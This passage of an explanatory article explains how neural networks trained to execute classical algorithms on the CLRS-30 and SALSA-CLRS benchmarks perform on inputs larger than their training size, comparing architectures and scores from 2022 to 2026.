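# How neural networks trained to execute classical algorithms perform on larger inputs

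## What is a neural algorithmic reasoner, and how is it tested on larger inputs?

A neural algorithmic reasoner is a neural network trained to carry out a known algorithm, such as one that sorts a list or finds the shortest route through a graph (a set of nodes joined by edges). Researchers train the network on small inputs, usually of about 16 elements, and then measure how often it is right on inputs larger than any in training. Staying accurate on these larger inputs is called size generalization.

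Veličković and Blundell (2021) set out the field's programme in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, with the aim of applying classical algorithms to raw data. These algorithms need clean inputs, such as a single travel time for every road, which real traffic data do not provide. Veličković and Blundell proposed to train a network on an algorithm with clean synthetic inputs, freeze the part that does the computing, and then train new outer layers to connect that part to raw data. The plan depends on the network having learned the algorithm itself. A sorting algorithm guarantees that if the input meets a precondition (for instance, it is a finite list of integers), the output will meet a postcondition (it is the same integers in ascending order), whatever the length of the list. A trained network has no such guarantee across sizes, or even for all inputs of one size.

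Algorithms make a good test of size generalization because the rule is the same at every size. In many other tasks for neural networks, harder examples also have less certain labels. With sorting, the correct answer for 10,000 numbers is as certain as the answer for ten, and a computer can generate either instantly. Testers can therefore generate as many examples as they need, at any size, and attribute every error to the network. Small examples don't fully determine the rule, though, because many different computations give the right answer on every list of 16 numbers in a training set, and some of them fail on a list of 64.

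The field grew out of work on sequences. Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, trained a recurrent network to take in short programs one character at a time and output their results. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, trained a different design on binary numbers of up to 20 bits. They found no errors in addition or multiplication at up to 2,000 bits, although usually only a few of the 729 models in each search got that far. Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, turned to graphs, training on 20 nodes and testing on up to 1,500. They compared the network to a programmer, who can inspect only small graphs by hand but expects the resulting algorithm to work on graphs of any size.

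### How an array becomes a graph

Most of the evidence on size generalization comes from CLRS-30, a benchmark that Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built at DeepMind and presented in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022). CLRS stands for Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who wrote the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. CLRS-30 represents every task as a graph of $n$ nodes, so that one kind of network can attempt any of them. A shortest-path problem already has nodes. In a sorting problem, each element of the list becomes a node, and in string matching, each character of the two strings does.

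Each piece of information is then attached to a node, an edge (a pair of nodes), or the whole graph. It can be a number, a category, a yes/no flag, a flag that exactly one node carries, or a pointer from one node to another. Every node also has a position, a number between 0 and 1 that records its place in the original order and is used to break ties. Edges hold quantities that belong to pairs of nodes. For example, when the task is to find the order of multiplying a chain of matrices that takes the fewest operations, the number of operations needed to multiply matrices $i$ through $j$ is stored on the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$.

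Many of the answers are represented as pointers. The solution to a shortest-path problem is a pointer from each node to the node before it on the best route. A sorted list is represented by a pointer from each element to the element before it, with the smallest element pointing to itself. The network therefore doesn't have to output a number or move values around.

The benchmark paper uses insertion sort on the array [5, 2, 4, 3, 1] as its worked example. Insertion sort builds a sorted section at the left end of the array by inserting each value in turn into its correct place there. The marker $j$ scans along the array, and the marker $i$ shows where the latest value went. The table gives the state after each insertion, with "4→2" meaning that the node holding 4 points to the node holding 2.

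| Step | Order of the list | Node marked $i$ | Node marked $j$ | Predecessor pointers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 | 5 | 5 | 5→5, 2→5, 4→2, 3→4, 1→3 |
| 1 | 2, 5, 4, 3, 1 | 2 | 5 | 2→2, 5→2, 4→5, 3→4, 1→3 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 | 4 | 5 | 2→2, 4→2, 5→4, 3→5, 1→3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 3 | 5 | 2→2, 3→2, 4→3, 5→4, 1→5 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 5 | 1→1, 2→1, 3→2, 4→3, 5→4 |

(The marker $j$ stays on 5 only because 5 is the largest value and always ends up last in the sorted stretch.)

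Each row is a set of hints, which record the algorithm's intermediate state at one step and which researchers can use as an extra training target. The full sequence of rows is the trajectory. Each step changes at most three pointers, however long the list is. The inserted node gets a new predecessor, and so may the node that now follows it and the node that used to follow it. But longer lists have longer trajectories, with 15 insertions for 16 elements and 63 for 64.

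Textbook insertion sort moves a value left one place at a time, which takes eight shifts for this array. CLRS-30 compresses these into four insertions, because a graph network can examine all the candidate places at once. Veličković and colleagues tried to arrange every algorithm so that one round of communication between nodes is enough to get from one set of hints to the next.

Hints also distinguish algorithms that produce the same output. Bubble sort, heapsort, quicksort and insertion sort all end with the same sorted list, so a correct final answer gives no evidence about which of them, if any, the network carried out. Researchers disagree about whether training on hints makes a network more accurate on larger inputs.

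### Encode, process, decode

The standard network has three parts. An encoder turns the current state of the problem into vectors, a processor updates those vectors, and a decoder turns them into hints or answers. *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner* (Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that many later papers build on. One step of it works as follows.

The encoder is a set of linear maps, one for each kind of input and hint. Each map produces a vector of 128 numbers. If a node has several pieces of information (its value, its position, whether it carries the marker $i$), the encoder adds their vectors. The result is a vector $x_i$ for each node $i$, a vector $p_{ij}$ for each pair of nodes, and one vector $g$ for the whole graph. The encoder computes these vectors again at every step.

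The processor does the real work, by message passing. It first joins each node's encoded vector end to end with the node's state from the previous step, $h_i$, which starts at zero:

$$z_i = [x_i, h_i]$$

Next it computes a message to node $i$ from every node $j$, and keeps the largest value in each coordinate:

$$m_i = \max_j f_m(z_i, z_j, p_{ij}, g)$$

Finally it combines the outcome with what the node already had, to give the new state $h_i'$:

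$$h_i' = f_r(z_i, m_i)$$

Here $f_m$ is a small three-layer network and $f_r$ is a single layer. Training sets the weights of both.

This could reproduce a row of the table, such as the one where 3 is inserted into the sorted stretch 2, 4, 5. The node holding 3 has to find the largest value in the stretch that is smaller than 3. If $f_m$ gives a high score to sorted values just below 3 and a low score to everything else, the maximum keeps the best candidate's score and drops the rest, however many there are.

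Shortest paths have the same shape. The Bellman–Ford algorithm keeps a tentative distance $d_i$ for each node and repeatedly applies

$$d_i \leftarrow \min\left(d_i,\ \min_j\,(d_j + w_{ji})\right)$$

where $w_{ji}$ is the length of the edge from $j$ to $i$. Each neighbour offers a candidate distance and the node keeps the best one. That resemblance led Veličković, Ying and colleagues to expect in 2019 that a maximum would work better than an average or a sum, and their results bear it out. With the maximum, the network's final shortest-path pointers were 96.8% correct on 20-node graphs, the training size, and 88.8% correct on 100-node graphs. With an average the figures were 93.2% and 43.9%. So the two designs looked almost equally good at the training size, and only the larger graphs separated them. The sum did worse than either at both sizes.

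The decoder follows the processor and, for most kinds of hint and output, is again a linear map. For a pointer, it computes a score $s_{ij}$ for every pair of nodes, and node $i$ points to the node $j$ with the highest score. The predicted hints then go back into the encoder, and the processor runs again with the same weights for the next step. After the last step, the decoder produces the output.

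Training adds together two kinds of error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{hint}}$$

The output loss compares the final answer with the true one. The hint loss compares the predicted hints with the recorded ones, averaged over all hints and all steps. For a pointer whose correct target is node $y_i$, the loss is the usual cross-entropy,

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{i y_i}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

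which is small when the correct node's score stands well above the others. Plain numbers, such as the distances in Bellman–Ford, use squared error instead.

An early mistake can cause errors in every later step, because each step starts from the hints predicted at the one before. During training, the original CLRS-30 baselines reduced this problem by giving the network the true hint instead of its own prediction half the time, a practice called teacher forcing. Ibarz and colleagues dropped it so that training would match testing, where the network must rely on its own predictions.

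Nothing in these formulas depends on $n$. The message function takes in one pair of nodes at a time, which with vectors of 128 numbers comes to 768 inputs whether the graph has 16 nodes or 16,000. A maximum works over any number of messages, the update handles one node at a time, and the pointer decoder scores one pair at a time. An ordinary feed-forward network with a fixed row of input units has no place to put a seventeenth element. A graph network simply applies the same small functions more often, and a longer trajectory only means going round the loop more times. (In the CLRS-30 baselines the true trajectory fixes the number of rounds, even at test time.)

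Computation still grows considerably with input size. In the standard setup, messages pass between all pairs of nodes, so one step takes 256 messages at 16 nodes and 4,096 at 64. A whole insertion sort takes roughly 3,800 messages at 16 nodes and 258,000 at 64. The architecture guarantees that the network will run on the larger input, but not that its answer will be right.

### The CLRS-30 protocol

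Veličković and colleagues began with 94 algorithms and data structures from the textbook and cut the list to 30. They excluded NP-hard problems, which have no known fast exact method, so that they could generate correct answers for large inputs. They also excluded tasks whose answer is a number, because the score would depend on how a network represents numbers. Two earlier papers on shortest-path lengths had used different representations and reported different measures. They kept shortest paths because the answer can be a set of pointers, with the distances used only as hints. They left out data structures because these do not define a task on their own, and merge sort because it needs extra memory that does not correspond to any element of the input.

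*The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024), a version of the benchmark for language models, argues more generally for using only polynomial-time algorithms because they are well-defined and finish in a manageable number of steps, qualities one would want in robust reasoning.

The 30 algorithms fall into eight families of very unequal size.

| Family | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Sorting (4) | insertion sort, bubble sort, heapsort, quicksort |
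| Searching (3) | minimum, binary search, quickselect |
| Divide and conquer (1) | maximum subarray |
| Greedy (2) | activity selection, task scheduling |
| Dynamic programming (3) | matrix chain multiplication, longest common subsequence, optimal binary search tree |
| Graphs (12) | depth-first search, breadth-first search, topological sorting, articulation points, bridges, strongly connected components, Kruskal, Prim, Bellman–Ford, Dijkstra, shortest paths in acyclic graphs, Floyd–Warshall |
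| Strings (2) | naïve matching, Knuth–Morris–Pratt |
| Geometry (3) | segment intersection, Graham scan, Jarvis' march |

Because twelve of the 30 algorithms are graph algorithms, an average over all 30 gives graph problems a lot of weight, while an average over the eight families gives maximum subarray alone as much weight as all twelve graph algorithms together.

For each algorithm, the benchmark supplies 1,000 training trajectories and 32 validation trajectories on inputs of 16 nodes, and 32 test trajectories on inputs of 64 nodes. For algorithms whose answer describes the whole graph, the test set is 64 times larger, to even out the number of predictions. Performance on the validation set determines which version of the network is kept from a training run. This set is in-distribution, meaning its inputs come from the same source as the training inputs, so performance at 64 nodes does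 not affect the choice. The test set is out-of-distribution, here because its inputs are larger.

Later papers keep the test size but often change the training data. Ibarz and colleagues trained on a mixture of sizes up to 16, generated new examples throughout training instead of reusing a fixed 1,000, and varied how densely connected the graphs were. Their networks saw far more variety than the 2022 baselines did, so differences between the two sets of scores reflect the training data as well as the network design. The benchmark is still widely used in 2026. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) names the gap between training and test size as one of two main challenges, and *FloydNet* (2026) follows the common practice of testing on larger inputs without true hints.

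The inputs are random. Numbers are drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and most graphs are Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which each possible edge is present with the same probability. Random testing is easy to repeat, but it can miss rare failures. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016) reports that a model with near-perfect results on decimal multiplication of up to 100 digits could get 2 × 2 right and still fail on the same problem with a long row of zeros in front of each 2, an input that random sampling would almost never produce.

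### What the scores count

CLRS-30 reports a micro-F1 score. It pools the individual predictions from all the test inputs and computes

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts true positives, $FP$ false positives and $FN$ false negatives. For pointers this comes to the same thing as accuracy, because each wrong pointer is at once a false positive (the node it picked) and a false negative (the node it missed). The two measures come apart for yes/no flags. If only a few nodes in a graph deserve a "yes", a network that answers "no" everywhere has high accuracy and an F1 of zero.

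Other work reports node accuracy, the share of single nodes answered correctly, or graph accuracy, the share of inputs on which every node is correct. *SALSA-CLRS*, a benchmark of six graph algorithms at up to 1,600 nodes, reports both where the task allows it. Minder, Grötschla and colleagues (2023), who introduced it, warn that node accuracy can mislead. Early papers also differed in how they scored answers. Kaiser and Sutskever counted an answer as correct only if every bit was right. *Learning to Execute* reports 99% accuracy on adding 9-digit numbers, but that score is per character, with the correct earlier digits supplied each time. Its authors expected a lower figure if the network had to write out the whole answer by itself.

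The gap between node accuracy and graph accuracy depends on input size. If a network gets each node right with probability 0.99 and errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is $0.99^n$, which is 85% at 16 nodes, 53% at 64, and about one in ten million at 1,600. Real errors tend to cluster. One misplaced element in a sorted list can make three pointers wrong at once. If every mistake did so, a network with 99% node accuracy at 64 elements would still get about one list in five wrong, compared with about half if errors were independent.

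## How much accuracy is lost on inputs four times the training size?

In 2022 the loss was about half. The message-passing network that Veličković and colleagues used as a baseline averaged 96.63% over the 30 CLRS-30 tasks at 16 nodes, the training size, and 51.02% at 64. In 2026 *FloydNet* cut the loss to about three points, from 99.92% to 96.64%. The newer network is therefore about as accurate at 64 nodes as the old baseline was at 16, although its errors are still some forty times as common at the larger size. (These are all micro-F1 scores.)

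### The 2022 baselines

Veličković and colleagues compared five processors, with three training runs each. The message-passing network takes the maximum over messages from all nodes, and the graph attention network takes a weighted average. The pointer graph network sends messages only along the edges and pointers in the input and hints. The memory network treats edges as stored items that nodes look up. In Deep Sets, the nodes exchange no messages.

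| Processor | 16 nodes, 30 tasks (%) | 64 nodes, 30 tasks (%) | 64 nodes, 8 families (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing | 96.63 | 51.02 | 44.99 |
| Graph attention | 95.66 | 44.69 | 43.17 |
| Pointer graph network | 89.47 | 52.31 | 50.84 |
| Deep Sets | 80.93 | 43.36 | 42.72 |
| Memory network | 57.92 | 38.03 | 38.88 |

The benchmark paper reports the last column, the average over families, in its main text. Later work usually quotes the figures 44.99% and 50.84%.

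The message-passing network scored above 90% on 27 of the 30 tasks at 16 nodes and on six at 64 nodes. For most tasks, the loss was far from the average. Breadth-first search, which explores a graph outward from a starting node, fell from 100% to 99.89%. Depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before backing up, fell from 100% to 6.54%. Bubble sort fell from 94.53% to 5.27% and naïve string matching from 100% to 3.92%. A researcher could not have predicted from the 16-node scores which of these tasks would stay accurate. Veličković and colleagues suspected that passing messages between all pairs of nodes gives a network more freedom to fit incidental features of its training inputs, such as their size.

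Nearly all of the pointer graph network's six-point lead over the message-passing network, 50.84% to 44.99%, comes from one task, maximum subarray (finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum). The pointer graph network scored 65.23% on that task against 20.30% for the message-passing network, and the task counts as a whole family by itself. On the other 29 tasks taken together, the message-passing network was very slightly ahead.

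Some of the weaker baselines did surprisingly well on individual tasks. The memory network had the lowest average but scored 71.53% on sorting, compared with 11.83% for the message-passing network. Deep Sets, which has no communication between nodes, reached 98.63% on breadth-first search, so a near-perfect score on that task is little evidence of a good processor.

### What Triplet-GMPNN changed

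Later in 2022, Ibarz and colleagues raised the family average to 74.14% and the task average to 75.98% with Triplet-GMPNN, a network that uses a gate and messages involving three nodes at a time. It scored above 90% on 11 of the 30 algorithms.

The gate deals with a mismatch between the processor and most algorithms. A step of insertion sort changes at most three pointers, but the standard processor rewrites the state of every node at every step. To leave a node alone, it has to learn to reproduce the old state exactly. Triplet-GMPNN computes an extra vector $u_i$ for each node, with entries between 0 and 1, and uses it to mix the new state $h_i'$ with the old state $h_i$:

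$$u_i = f_g(z_i, m_i), \qquad \hat{h}_i = u_i \odot h_i' + (1 - u_i) \odot h_i$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, and $f_g$ is a small network ending in a logistic function. Ibarz and colleagues set its final bias to −3 at the start of training, so the entries of $u_i$ are initially about 0.05. Nodes therefore keep nearly all of their old state unless training changes these values.

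The triplet messages are for algorithms that store values on pairs of nodes. Floyd–Warshall, which finds the shortest distance between every pair of nodes in a graph, is the clearest case. Its estimate $d_{ij}$ of the distance from $i$ to $j$ follows the rule

$$d_{ij} \leftarrow \min_k\,(d_{ik} + d_{kj})$$

If the best known route from $i$ to $j$ has length 10, and there is a node $k$ with $d_{ik} = 3$ and $d_{kj} = 4$, the estimate drops to 7. The standard processor keeps its states on nodes, so at 64 nodes the vector for node $i$ would have to carry what the rule needs about 63 other nodes. Triplet-GMPNN computes a message for each triple and keeps the maximum over the middle node:

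$$t_{ijk} = \psi(h_i, h_j, h_k, p_{ij}, p_{ik}, p_{kj}, g), \qquad h_{ij} = \phi\left(\max_k t_{ijk}\right)$$

The functions $\psi$ and $\phi$ are learned, and the result $h_{ij}$ belongs to the pair. The formula has the same form as the Floyd–Warshall rule, with a learned maximum in place of the minimum. A graph of 64 nodes has 262,144 triples, so to limit the computation, each triple gets only eight numbers, which $\phi$ then expands to 128. The score on Floyd–Warshall rose from 26.74% with the message-passing baseline to 48.52%. The score on Kruskal's algorithm, which builds the tree of least total weight connecting a graph by taking edges in order of weight, rose from 70.97% to 89.80%. Ibarz and colleagues presume that the triplets made it easier to sort the edges.

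Sorting needed a change to the decoder. The ordinary decoder chooses each element's predecessor separately, so two elements can choose the same one, and then the pointers do not describe a list at all. Early versions of the network often made this mistake on larger inputs. Suppose three elements have these probabilities for their predecessors:

| Element | Predecessor A | Predecessor B | Predecessor C |
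|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | – | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | – |

When each row is considered separately, A and C both point to B. Ibarz and colleagues first made the smallest element point to the largest, with a separate flag to mark where the list begins. Every element is then the predecessor of exactly one other, so in a correct answer each row and each column contains a single 1. They then applied the Sinkhorn operator, which repeatedly divides each row by its sum, then each column by its sum. In this example, the scores converge to 0.57 for each of A→B, B→C and C→A, and 0.43 for each pointer of the reverse cycle. C now points to A instead of B because A already points to B. Ibarz and colleagues sharpened the scores with a temperature of 0.1 before applying the operator, which here would raise the 0.57 to about 0.94.

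The operator pushes the pointers towards a valid list, which may still be in the wrong order. Bubble sort rose from 5.27% to 67.68%, but heapsort rose only from 10.94% to 31.04%. Sorting was the only family in which Triplet-GMPNN did not beat every 2022 baseline. It scored 60.37%, below the memory network's 71.53%.

The training data changed too, and the effect is clearest in string matching, which uses 20 nodes in training and 80 in testing. In the original training data, the pattern to be found always had four characters. Ibarz and colleagues varied its length from one to eight and replaced the evenly spaced position values with random ones. Accuracy on naïve string matching rose from 3.92% to 78.67%, but the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, which avoids rechecking characters it has already matched, reached only 19.51%.

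The 2022 jump came from several improvements. When Ibarz and colleagues applied them to the pointer graph network, its family average rose from 50.84% to 69.31%, so most of the gain did not depend on which processor they started from. They also trained one processor on all 30 tasks at once, and it matched the 30 separate networks on average, though the gate did not help in this setting.

### From 2024 to 2026

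Progress in the next few years was slower and less even. *FloydNet* reports an average of 75.78% over the 30 tasks for the recurrent aggregator of Xu and Veličković (2024), which combines incoming messages with a recurrent network instead of taking their maximum. That is no better than Triplet-GMPNN overall, but the two models' scores differ widely on individual tasks. The recurrent aggregator scored 94.15% on sorting and 87.08% on quickselect, which finds the element of a given rank in an unsorted list. Triplet-GMPNN had scored 0.47% on quickselect, below the 1.6% expected from picking one of 64 elements at random. On dynamic programming, where an algorithm builds up a table of answers to smaller problems, the recurrent aggregator scored 42.69%, about half of Triplet-GMPNN's score.

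The same table lists 80.13% for the Edge Transformer, an attention network with states on pairs of nodes, and 82.89% for G-ForgetNet, which discards the state carried over from earlier steps. Both results are from 2024, although the Edge Transformer is older.

In 2026, *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* turned from the processor to the encoder. In ordinary training, the encoder gets feedback only through the processor and decoder that follow it. If the encoder throws away something the processor needs, the training error does not show where the fault lies. The reconstruction method adds a second set of decoders, which take the encoder's vectors and try to recover the hints that went in. Training then minimises

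$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}^{(t)} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}^{(t)}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the error in predicting the next state, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the error in recovering the current one, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. This extra loss brought only marginal gains while the encoder was a set of linear maps. The method worked once the encoder had its own round of message passing and its own gate, so the improvement belongs to the combination.

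With Triplet-GMPNN as the processor, the average over tasks rose from 83.63% to 87.11%. A second version hides some of the hints from the encoder and trains it to fill them in from the rest. In depth-first search, for instance, a node with a discovery time but no finishing time must be one the search has entered but not left. This version reached 88.41%, but that figure uses the best of five settings for the share of hints to hide, so it is probably slightly too high.

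The gain from 83.63% to 87.11% came entirely from graph algorithms and sorting. About a third of it came from depth-first search, which went from around 60% to nearly 100%. Searching got slightly worse, from 61.14% to 58.89%, and so did string matching and geometry.

*FloydNet* achieved a larger gain by building the whole processor around vectors for every ordered pair of nodes. To update the pair $(i, k)$, it combines the vectors of $(i, j)$ and $(j, k)$ for every possible middle node $j$ and takes a weighted average of the results. Triplet-GMPNN used triples only to supplement its main processor, with eight numbers per triple.

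More training data also improved accuracy on larger inputs. At 64 nodes, FloydNet averaged 90.13% with the benchmark's fixed training set and 96.64% with the same settings and an unlimited supply of new examples. At 16 nodes, the training size, the two versions scored 99.00% and 99.92%, so the extra data added less than one percentage point there, compared with 6.5 points at 64 nodes. On Knuth–Morris–Pratt, both versions scored 100% on the small inputs, but on the large ones the version with fixed data scored 27.37% and the version with unlimited data scored 99.43%.

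*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, November 2026) reports the highest average for a single network. Its design also keeps a vector for every pair of nodes, but half of the processor's channels count how many middle nodes pass two learned tests, and then output only whether one count is larger than or equal to another. Trained without hints, it averaged 97.04% with one network per task and 97.20% with one network for all 30. Size alone clearly doesn't explain these networks' accuracy on larger inputs, since each single-task network has fewer than 200,000 parameters, whereas FloydNet has 20 million with eight layers and 144 million with 64.

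Mohsenvand also reports 97.98% for a composite that uses different versions of the network for different tasks. Mohsenvand made some of those choices after seeing results, and the average is 94.77% when every choice follows the original registration.

### Scores by family

| Family (number of tasks) | Message passing, 2022 | Pointer graph network, 2022 | Triplet-GMPNN, 2022 | Reconstruction with masking, 2026 | FloydNet, 2026 |
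|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting (4) | 11.83 | 15.45 | 60.37 | 90.51 | 100.00 |
| Searching (3) | 41.20 | 56.11 | 58.61 | 61.22 | 91.60 |
| Divide and conquer (1) | 20.30 | 65.23 | 76.36 | 81.54 | 86.20 |
| Greedy (2) | 82.39 | 75.84 | 91.21 | 94.35 | 93.17 |
| Dynamic programming (3) | 65.10 | 70.58 | 81.99 | 87.55 | 90.02 |
| Graphs (12) | 62.79 | 60.25 | 81.41 | 94.74 | 98.60 |
| Strings (2) | 3.21 | 2.04 | 49.09 | 74.72 | 99.72 |
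| Geometry (3) | 73.11 | 61.19 | 94.09 | 95.83 | 99.68 |
| Average of families | 44.99 | 50.84 | 74.14 | 85.06 | 94.87 |
| Average of tasks | 51.02 | 52.31 | 75.98 | 88.41 | 96.64 |

(Scores are percentages at 64 nodes, or 80 for strings. The family averages for the two 2026 methods follow from the rows above them.)

Sorting and string matching, the two worst algorithm families for the message-passing network in 2022, are now the two best. Dynamic programming and greedy algorithms started with much higher accuracy and have improved much less.

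Comparisons across years depend on how the scores are averaged. The reconstruction method improves on Triplet-GMPNN by 12 points when both are averaged over tasks, and by 11 when both are averaged over algorithm families. Comparing its 88.41% with the well-known 74.14% for Triplet-GMPNN gives a gain of 14 points, but those two figures are averaged differently.

### Which algorithms are nearly solved, and which stay hard

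*FloydNet* scored 100% in all three runs on 13 of the 30 tasks: the four sorting algorithms, minimum, naïve string matching, breadth-first and depth-first search, topological sorting, articulation points, bridges, Bellman–Ford and shortest paths in acyclic graphs. It scored above 99% on another six and below 90% on only three. The table shows the seven lowest scores, with the standard deviation over the three runs.

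| Task | Message passing, 16 nodes | Message passing, 64 nodes | Triplet-GMPNN, 64 nodes | FloydNet, 64 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickselect | 88.74 | 1.43 | 0.47 | 80.33 ± 8.05 |
| Optimal binary search tree | 93.88 | 62.23 | 73.77 | 82.87 ± 0.96 |
| Maximum subarray | 95.13 | 20.30 | 76.36 | 86.20 ± 0.95 |
| Strongly connected components | 100.00 | 24.37 | 43.43 | 90.07 ± 0.57 |
| Task scheduling | 100.00 | 84.11 | 87.25 | 91.05 ± 1.75 |
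| Matrix chain order | 99.12 | 79.84 | 91.68 | 91.50 ± 1.41 |
| Binary search | 94.19 | 36.83 | 77.58 | 94.47 ± 5.26 |

On quickselect and binary search, runs that differ only in their random seed end up several points apart, so some find a noticeably better solution than others. On the optimal binary search tree and strongly connected components, the standard deviations between runs are below one point, so retraining with another seed is unlikely to help.

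Mohsenvand traced the errors on strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes that can all reach one another. In most wrong answers, the network chose the right group but the wrong entry point, a node that edges from other groups lead into. Small random graphs rarely contain a group with several entry points, so the network had few training examples of choosing between them. Adding training graphs with many such groups raised the score from 90.02% to 98.21%. Mohsenvand then reached 97.12% with a method that does not require diagnosing the problem first. It makes small changes to training graphs and, when several trained networks give different answers on a changed graph, adds that graph to the training set.

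The optimal binary search tree seems to be hard for another reason. The task is to arrange keys in a tree so that the common ones are quick to find, and the textbook solution applies a short rule to longer and longer ranges of keys. Mohsenvand found that gradient descent did not learn this rule from final answers. A search through all the programs in a small language found it from 200 training inputs, and the resulting program was right on every test input. Mohsenvand had designed the language with the answer in mind, which made the search easier. Still, the result suggests that the training examples contain enough information and that the usual training method fails to use it.

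Scores on task scheduling and matrix chain order have improved less than their high values suggest. All five 2022 baselines, including Deep Sets, scored between 82% and 85% on task scheduling, so only scores above about 85% are informative. On matrix chain order, FloydNet does no better than Triplet-GMPNN did four years earlier.

Large spreads also occur on tasks that now look easy. FloydNet averaged 89.70% on bubble sort when trained on the fixed dataset, with a standard deviation of 17.41 points. The recurrent aggregator scored 26.32% on articulation points (nodes whose removal splits a graph), with a standard deviation of 27.34 points. With the masked reconstruction method, the string family had a spread of 18.72 points over four runs. On tasks like these, an average over three or four runs is a poor guide to how the next trained network will perform.

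### Why the scores do not form one ranking

Papers report at least three different averages for Triplet-GMPNN over the same 30 tasks. Ibarz and colleagues reported 75.98%, *FloydNet* lists it at 80.04%, and the baseline in *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* scored 83.63%. These averages span nearly eight points, while the improvement from reconstruction and masking is less than five. Comparisons within a paper are much safer than comparisons between papers because both networks had the same training.

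The studies differ in how much they trained their models. The 2022 baselines trained for 10,000 steps of 32 examples each, so they used each of their 1,000 examples about 320 times. Triplet-GMPNN trained for the same number of steps but with fresh examples. FloydNet trained for up to 80,000 steps. Mohsenvand trained for 80,000 steps, drawing from 80,000 examples at each of five sizes. The number of runs also varies: three for the 2022 baselines, FloydNet and Mohsenvand, four for the reconstruction method, and ten for Triplet-GMPNN.

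Hints also make scores harder to compare, most clearly on depth-first search. FloydNet scores 100% on this task with hints and 75.10% without them, while Mohsenvand's score without hints is 72.97%. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025), which recasts the learning of algorithms as reinforcement learning, notes that another method, Hint-ReLIC, reached 100% on the task using extra hints with reversed pointers, which the standard benchmark does not supply. FloydNet's overall average is 96.64% when ten of its 30 scores come from runs with hints, and 94.81% when none do.

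Papers also differ in what they test and how they score it. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* covers only some of the graph tasks and reports whether solutions are correct. The reconstruction paper describes its score as an F1 averaged over all the hints at each step, while the original benchmark scores only the final output. In task scheduling, Mohsenvand's network for all 30 tasks receives the deadlines divided by the input size. This change is not part of the benchmark, and it raised the network's score on that task from 91.85% to 99.07%.

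The top scores in the table are especially close. Mohsenvand's model scores 97.04%, 0.4 points above FloydNet's published average, but it scores higher than FloydNet on ten tasks, the same on seven and lower on 13. Mohsenvand also tested a series of earlier designs on the official test inputs before choosing the final one, so those inputs were not entirely new to the design process.

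## What happens on inputs up to a hundred times the training size?

Accuracy keeps falling, by an amount that depends on the algorithm and the type of graph. Minder and colleagues trained three networks on graphs of at most 16 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 1,600. On breadth-first search at 1,600 nodes, their pointer graph network still got 98.9% of nodes right on graphs of the same random type as the training graphs, but only 40.3% on graphs of another type. Its graph accuracy, the share of graphs with every node correct, was 0.0% on both types.

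### Why CLRS-30 is hard to scale up

CLRS-30 links every node to every other node and uses a flag to mark which links are real edges. The number of messages therefore grows with the square of the size, from 4,096 per step at 64 nodes to 2.56 million at 1,600. If each message is a vector of 128 four-byte numbers, the messages for one step at the larger size fill 1.3 gigabytes. The triplet messages in Triplet-GMPNN grow with the cube of the size. At 1,600 nodes there are 4.1 billion triples, and even at eight numbers per triple they would need about 130 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on the graphics card that Minder and colleagues used. FloydNet's computation also grows with the cube of the size, so the designs that do best at 64 nodes are among those that need the most computing resources at 1,600.

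Memory is also a problem. According to Minder and colleagues, a CLRS-30 dataset of 1,000 graphs with 1,600 nodes each does not fit in 64 gigabytes of RAM. They thought tests at ten times the training size might still be feasible, but not at a hundred times.

SALSA-CLRS avoids this by sending messages only along the edges of the graph itself, and by keeping those edges few. In CLRS-30, the chance $p$ that an edge exists does not depend on the size of the graph. With $p = 0.25$, a node has about four neighbours in a 16-node graph and about 400 in a 1,600-node graph. SALSA-CLRS instead uses

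$$p = c\,\frac{\ln n}{n}$$

with $c$ drawn at random between 1 and 2. Below $c = 1$, large random graphs usually fall into disconnected pieces, so this is about as sparse as they can be. A node in a 1,600-node graph then has between 7 and 15 neighbours on average, and one step takes roughly 12,000 to 24,000 messages instead of 2.56 million. Minder and colleagues ran graphs of 32,768 nodes in under 8 gigabytes.

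Sparse graphs also make the problem harder, which CLRS-30 doesn't show because all nodes can exchange messages and information crosses the whole graph in one step. On a sparse graph, information from a node ten edges away needs ten steps to arrive, and the network has to keep it intact through all of them.

A decoder that scores only neighbouring pairs can handle fewer tasks, because each pointer in an answer has to lead to a neighbour. This is always true in breadth-first search, but in topological sorting the next node in the order can be anywhere in the graph, so the decoder would have to score all pairs again. *MINAR* (2026), which uses SALSA-CLRS to look for the parts of a trained network that carry out each algorithm, counts seven CLRS-30 tasks that fit on sparse graphs. Sorting, searching, string matching and dynamic programming are not among them, so the results at 1,600 nodes don't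 show how networks would do on those tasks at that size.

### Six algorithms and three kinds of graph

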